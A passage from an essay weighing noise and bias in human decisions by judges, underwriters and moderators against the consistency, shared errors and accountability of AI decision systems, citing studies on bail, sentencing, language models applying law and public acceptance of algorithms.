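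The table gives results from two such audits at an insurance company and two similar studies of judges. The burglary case comes from a review of the book on Econlib, an economics website. The larger study of judges is *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981). Sibony and Sunstein summarise its main result in *Noise*. The figure for claims adjusters comes from *How noisy is your company* in strategy+business.

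| Who answered | What they assessed | How far they differed |
|---|---|---|
| 47 judges | One burglary case | From 30 days in jail and a $100 fine to five years in prison |
| 208 US federal judges | 16 invented criminal cases | By 3.5 years between two random judges, when the average sentence was seven years |
| Insurance underwriters | The price of identical policies | By 55% between two typical underwriters |
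| Claims adjusters | The payout on identical claims | By 43% between two typical adjusters |

Each percentage is the difference between two answers divided by their average. If one underwriter priced a policy at €7,250 and another at €12,750, they would differ by 55%. Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 executives how much variation they expected in judgements of this kind, and the median answer was 10%.

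Pricing an insurance policy mainly means predicting future costs, so people can be very inconsistent even where nobody disputes the category. In sentencing, more of the variation probably reflects differences in values. Sibony and Sunstein distinguish judges who are stricter overall from judges who rank the same offenders differently, for example because one cares more about a vulnerable victim. They find the second kind of difference is often larger. More care would not remove it, because each judge may be applying sincere views about what people deserve.

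Real judges have more time than participants in an experiment and hear arguments from both sides, but they still differ in the sentences they give. When TRAC compared judges' typical prison sentences within each of 159 federal courthouses, it found no difference in seven courthouses and a gap of at least 16 months in half. Special circumstances might explain some of the gaps.

Kahneman treats inconsistency as a source of error equal in standing to bias, which is the average error:

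mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose underwriters price a policy €100 too high on average, and their prices typically vary by €300 around that average. Their mean squared error is 100² + 300² = 100,000. A system that always prices the policy €320 too high is perfectly consistent, but its mean squared error is 320² = 102,400, so it is slightly less accurate than the underwriters.

An insurer can eventually measure bias by comparing premiums with claims. Nobody has a list of correct prison sentences, so a noise audit of judges shows how much their sentences vary but not how biased they are. The audit would find no noise in a system that gave every offender the same excessive sentence.

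Organisations can also reduce noise without AI by averaging several independent judgements or having people score each part of a question separately before reaching an overall view. Under a 1984 law, US federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines. Kahneman says that after the guidelines became advisory in 2005, noise returned to roughly its previous level and the judges were happier.

### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

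The 2018 study of bail in New York by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues is probably the best-known evidence that a model can outperform judges. They calculated that the model could reduce jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. Their other main result, as Sunstein explains in a lecture on the Blog of the APA, *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), was that the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did.

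Comparing a model with a judge is difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, which do not mention jobs. A judge releases the 60 who have a job to return to and jails the other 40. Six of the 60, or 10%, fail to come back to court. A model trained on those 60 would predict that four of the 40 jailed defendants would also fail to return, when the true number might be 16. The judge would then appear to have jailed people needlessly.

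Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this problem by using differences in how strict judges are. Suppose two groups of judges receive similar cases, and the lenient group releases 90 defendants in 100 while the stricter group releases 80. The researchers know what happened to all 90, so they can use the model to pick ten of them to jail and count the crimes that the other 80 committed. They then compare that count with the number of crimes committed by the 80 defendants whom the stricter judges released. In this test, the model's extra detentions cut crime by 75.8% more than the stricter judges' did.

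The test works only for jailing more people. The claim that a court could jail 41.9% fewer requires an assumption about how people whom judges had jailed would behave if released. Kleinberg and colleagues still found gains under more pessimistic assumptions, but such a calculation is weaker evidence than a trial.

Some of the judges' mistakes are clear from observed outcomes. Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to return to court. Sunstein attributes much of this to judges giving too much weight to the current charge, which made them lenient with high-risk people accused of something minor. In a 2018 study of bail in Miami and Philadelphia, David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that judges were racially biased against Black defendants, so human decisions are not a neutral baseline for fairness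 either.

### Language models beside judges and moderators

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, tested a language model on a much more ordinary case than their war-crimes appeal. A woman injured in a car accident had been awarded $750,000 for pain and similar harms, and a court had to choose which state's law applied. Kansas law capped such awards at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap. In some versions, a clear rule required the court to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In others, the choice depended on a flexible standard, namely which state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experimenters counted the state where both parties lived as the correct answer under the standard.

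In an earlier experiment, researchers had given the case to 61 US federal judges. Posner and Saran gave it 200 times to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The table averages the results across the four versions of the case under each kind of law.

| | Judges followed the law | GPT-5 followed the law |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rule | 77% | 100% |
| Flexible standard | 45% | 100% |

The judges' overall figure was only 52%, because more of them happened to receive the versions on which judges did badly. They had 50 minutes and no clerks, and the percentages are imprecise because there were about eight judges per version. Even so, GPT-5 did clearly better under the rule, as supporters of the proposal would expect.

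The model's lead over the judges was larger under the standard, but that result is harder to interpret. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard has only one correct answer, since the legal materials allowed judges to consider other connections, such as where the accident happened. If it has more than one, some of the judges' "errors" were lawful uses of discretion. A model's advantage in consistency may therefore be largest in cases where it is unclear whether the model is right.

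GPT-4.1, which was also in the experiment, was consistently wrong. It followed the standard every time and never followed the rule, apparently because it always chose the law of the state where both people lived. By contrast, Posner and Saran cite tests by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which some models from 2024 gave unstable answers to up to half of a set of legal questions, even with the adjustable randomness turned off.

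Language models can also come close to human examiners. In research that Posner and Saran cite in their earlier paper, models' marks for law exams correlated with professors' marks at up to 0.93. That is high, but a model that gave every student ten marks fewer than the professors did would correlate perfectly with them and fail many more students.

Trained people still outperformed AI models in at least one commercial test of content moderation. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the advertising-technology company Zefr, compared six models from 2024 and early 2025 with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos. The models answered questions such as whether a video featured alcohol. The reviewers had an F1 score of 0.98 and cost $974. The two best models had a score of 0.91, and one of them cost $28. The reviewers' score was based on a senior colleague's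 checks, so it measures how well they applied the company's policy, not whether the policy was right.

Newer models often agree with one another, but this does not make them accurate. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 made mostly the same moderation decisions. When Llama 4 applied the rules of the social network Bluesky to randomly chosen posts, it found 83% of the violations, but 70% of the posts it flagged were permitted.

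### The case for a consistent system

The evidence on asylum and sentencing supports an argument against the proposal. Many contested fields are the ones where people are least consistent, so those fields may gain the most from a system that treats like cases alike. Sunstein's *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) argues that public agencies can use algorithms to prevent unequal treatment and reduce bias, but warns that an algorithm may learn discrimination from its data. Coglianese and Lai's *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022) adds that officials should compare a proposed system with the people now doing the work, not with perfection.

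The argument is strongest where chance decides something important. An asylum seeker who loses because a clerk randomly assigned the case to one judge instead of another has a serious complaint, even if nobody can say which judge was right. A single AI system would remove that complaint if it gave consistent answers.

Critics reply that consistent decisions can still be invalid, and the evidence for this is strong. GPT-4.1 was wrong under the clear rule every time, so a court that used it would have treated all such plaintiffs alike, but wrongly. A noise audit alone therefore cannot justify replacing people with an AI system. Separate evidence must show that the system measures the right thing. This criticism does not show that people's decisions are more valid.

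A further reply is that a single system repeats the same error wherever it is used. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants. If their errors are independent, all three reject only one suitable applicant in 1,000. If they use the same system, all three reject one in ten. The total number of wrong rejections is the same, but the shared system concentrates them on people who then have nowhere else to apply. An appeal also achieves less if the same system decides it.

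There is some evidence that different AI systems make the same errors. Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied commercial systems for text, images and speech, and found that some people received wrong results from every available system. In the Zefr test, all six models wrongly put a Japanese video about caffeine addiction in the category for drugs, alcohol and tobacco. But people share errors too, and a single faulty system can be easier to correct than thousands of officials making different mistakes, because the cases it affected can be traced together. Once the Australian government accepted that Robodebt's averaging was unlawful, it could identify and cancel every debt that relied on it.

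### Disagreement as a way for rules to change

Officials who depart from a rule may help to change it. In the car accident experiment, the judges chose the law without a cap 69% of the time, although it was the correct choice in only 54% of cases. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her award. The judges took part in 2017 and 2018, and the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019. Courts in other states have also struck down caps.

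This history shows that human judges change the law, but not that they had to decide cases inconsistently to do so. The Kansas court published its reasons, which other people could challenge, whereas most judges in the experiment did not mention the cap's effect on the award. A judge who quietly departs from the rule helps one plaintiff but gives the legislature little to respond to. Rules can also change through elections, protests and appeals, which remain possible when an AI system decides routine cases.

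*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) makes a similar case about online communities, where moderation includes deliberation, appeals and interpreting shared values. Its claim that AI can only look backward goes too far, since a community can rewrite a model's instructions as soon as its members change their minds. But someone has to notice that the old instructions no longer suit the members, and one sign is that moderators keep disagreeing about a kind of joke. A platform that automates all its decisions would need another way to find out, such as regularly asking a sample of users to judge the same posts.

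### Someone to answer for the decision

The argument from responsibility rests mainly on principle. A judge who refuses asylum can be named, questioned on appeal and sometimes disciplined, and many people think anyone with power over others should be accountable in this way. A model cannot lose its job or feel guilty about a mistake, and testing its accuracy would not settle whether that matters.

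One of the argument's two empirical claims is that questioning a person reveals why they decided as they did. But judges' written reasons often leave out what influenced them, though the judges may not intend to deceive anyone. A researcher can give a model many versions of one case, as Posner and Saran did, and see whether making the defendant more sympathetic changes the result. Nobody can do this with a judge, who would remember the first hearing. This makes the model easier to test in some respects, but no more accountable for the results.

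The other claim is that officials face consequences for their decisions. Whether they do varies by institution. US immigration judges work for the executive, which has removed judges whose decisions it apparently disliked, so being answerable to a superior can conflict with fairness to an applicant. With an automated system, the agency and the people who approved it can still be held responsible, if the law identifies them. A ban guarantees that a person makes each decision, but not that the person is independent or that anyone reviews the work.

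### Where people accept machine decisions

People seem to divide decisions much as the proposal does. In an experiment published in 2018, Min Kyung Lee had people read about decisions made by either an algorithm or a human manager. Participants considered the two equally fair and trustworthy for assigning and scheduling work, which Lee classed as mechanical tasks. They considered the algorithm less fair and trusted it less for hiring and evaluating workers, which seemed to need human skills.

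Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann (2019) ran four online laboratory studies with more than 1,400 participants and two field studies with more than 56,000. They also found that people relied less on algorithms for tasks that seemed subjective. But describing a task as more objective made people more willing to use an algorithm for it, even though the algorithm's ability had not changed.

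Other results complicate the pattern. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, including advice on how attractive one person would find another. In 2025, Xin Qin and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 163 studies that may help reconcile these findings. They concluded that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment, and otherwise tend to prefer a person. An applicant might therefore object to automated hiring because she wants an employer to consider her as an individual, whether or not she thinks merit is a contested category.

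Procedure also matters. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022) found that people considered AI judges less fair than human ones, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and its decisions were easier to interpret. A court could make both changes, and so make an AI judge seem fairer, without improving its decisions.

Sunstein expects public approval of algorithms to grow as they perform well, according to The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023). An experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) casts doubt on this. People who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a person, because they lost confidence in it more quickly than in a person after a mistake. Acceptance can therefore fall while a system is outperforming people. It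 can also rise for no good reason, for instance if a company starts calling its merit scores "data analysis" without changing them.
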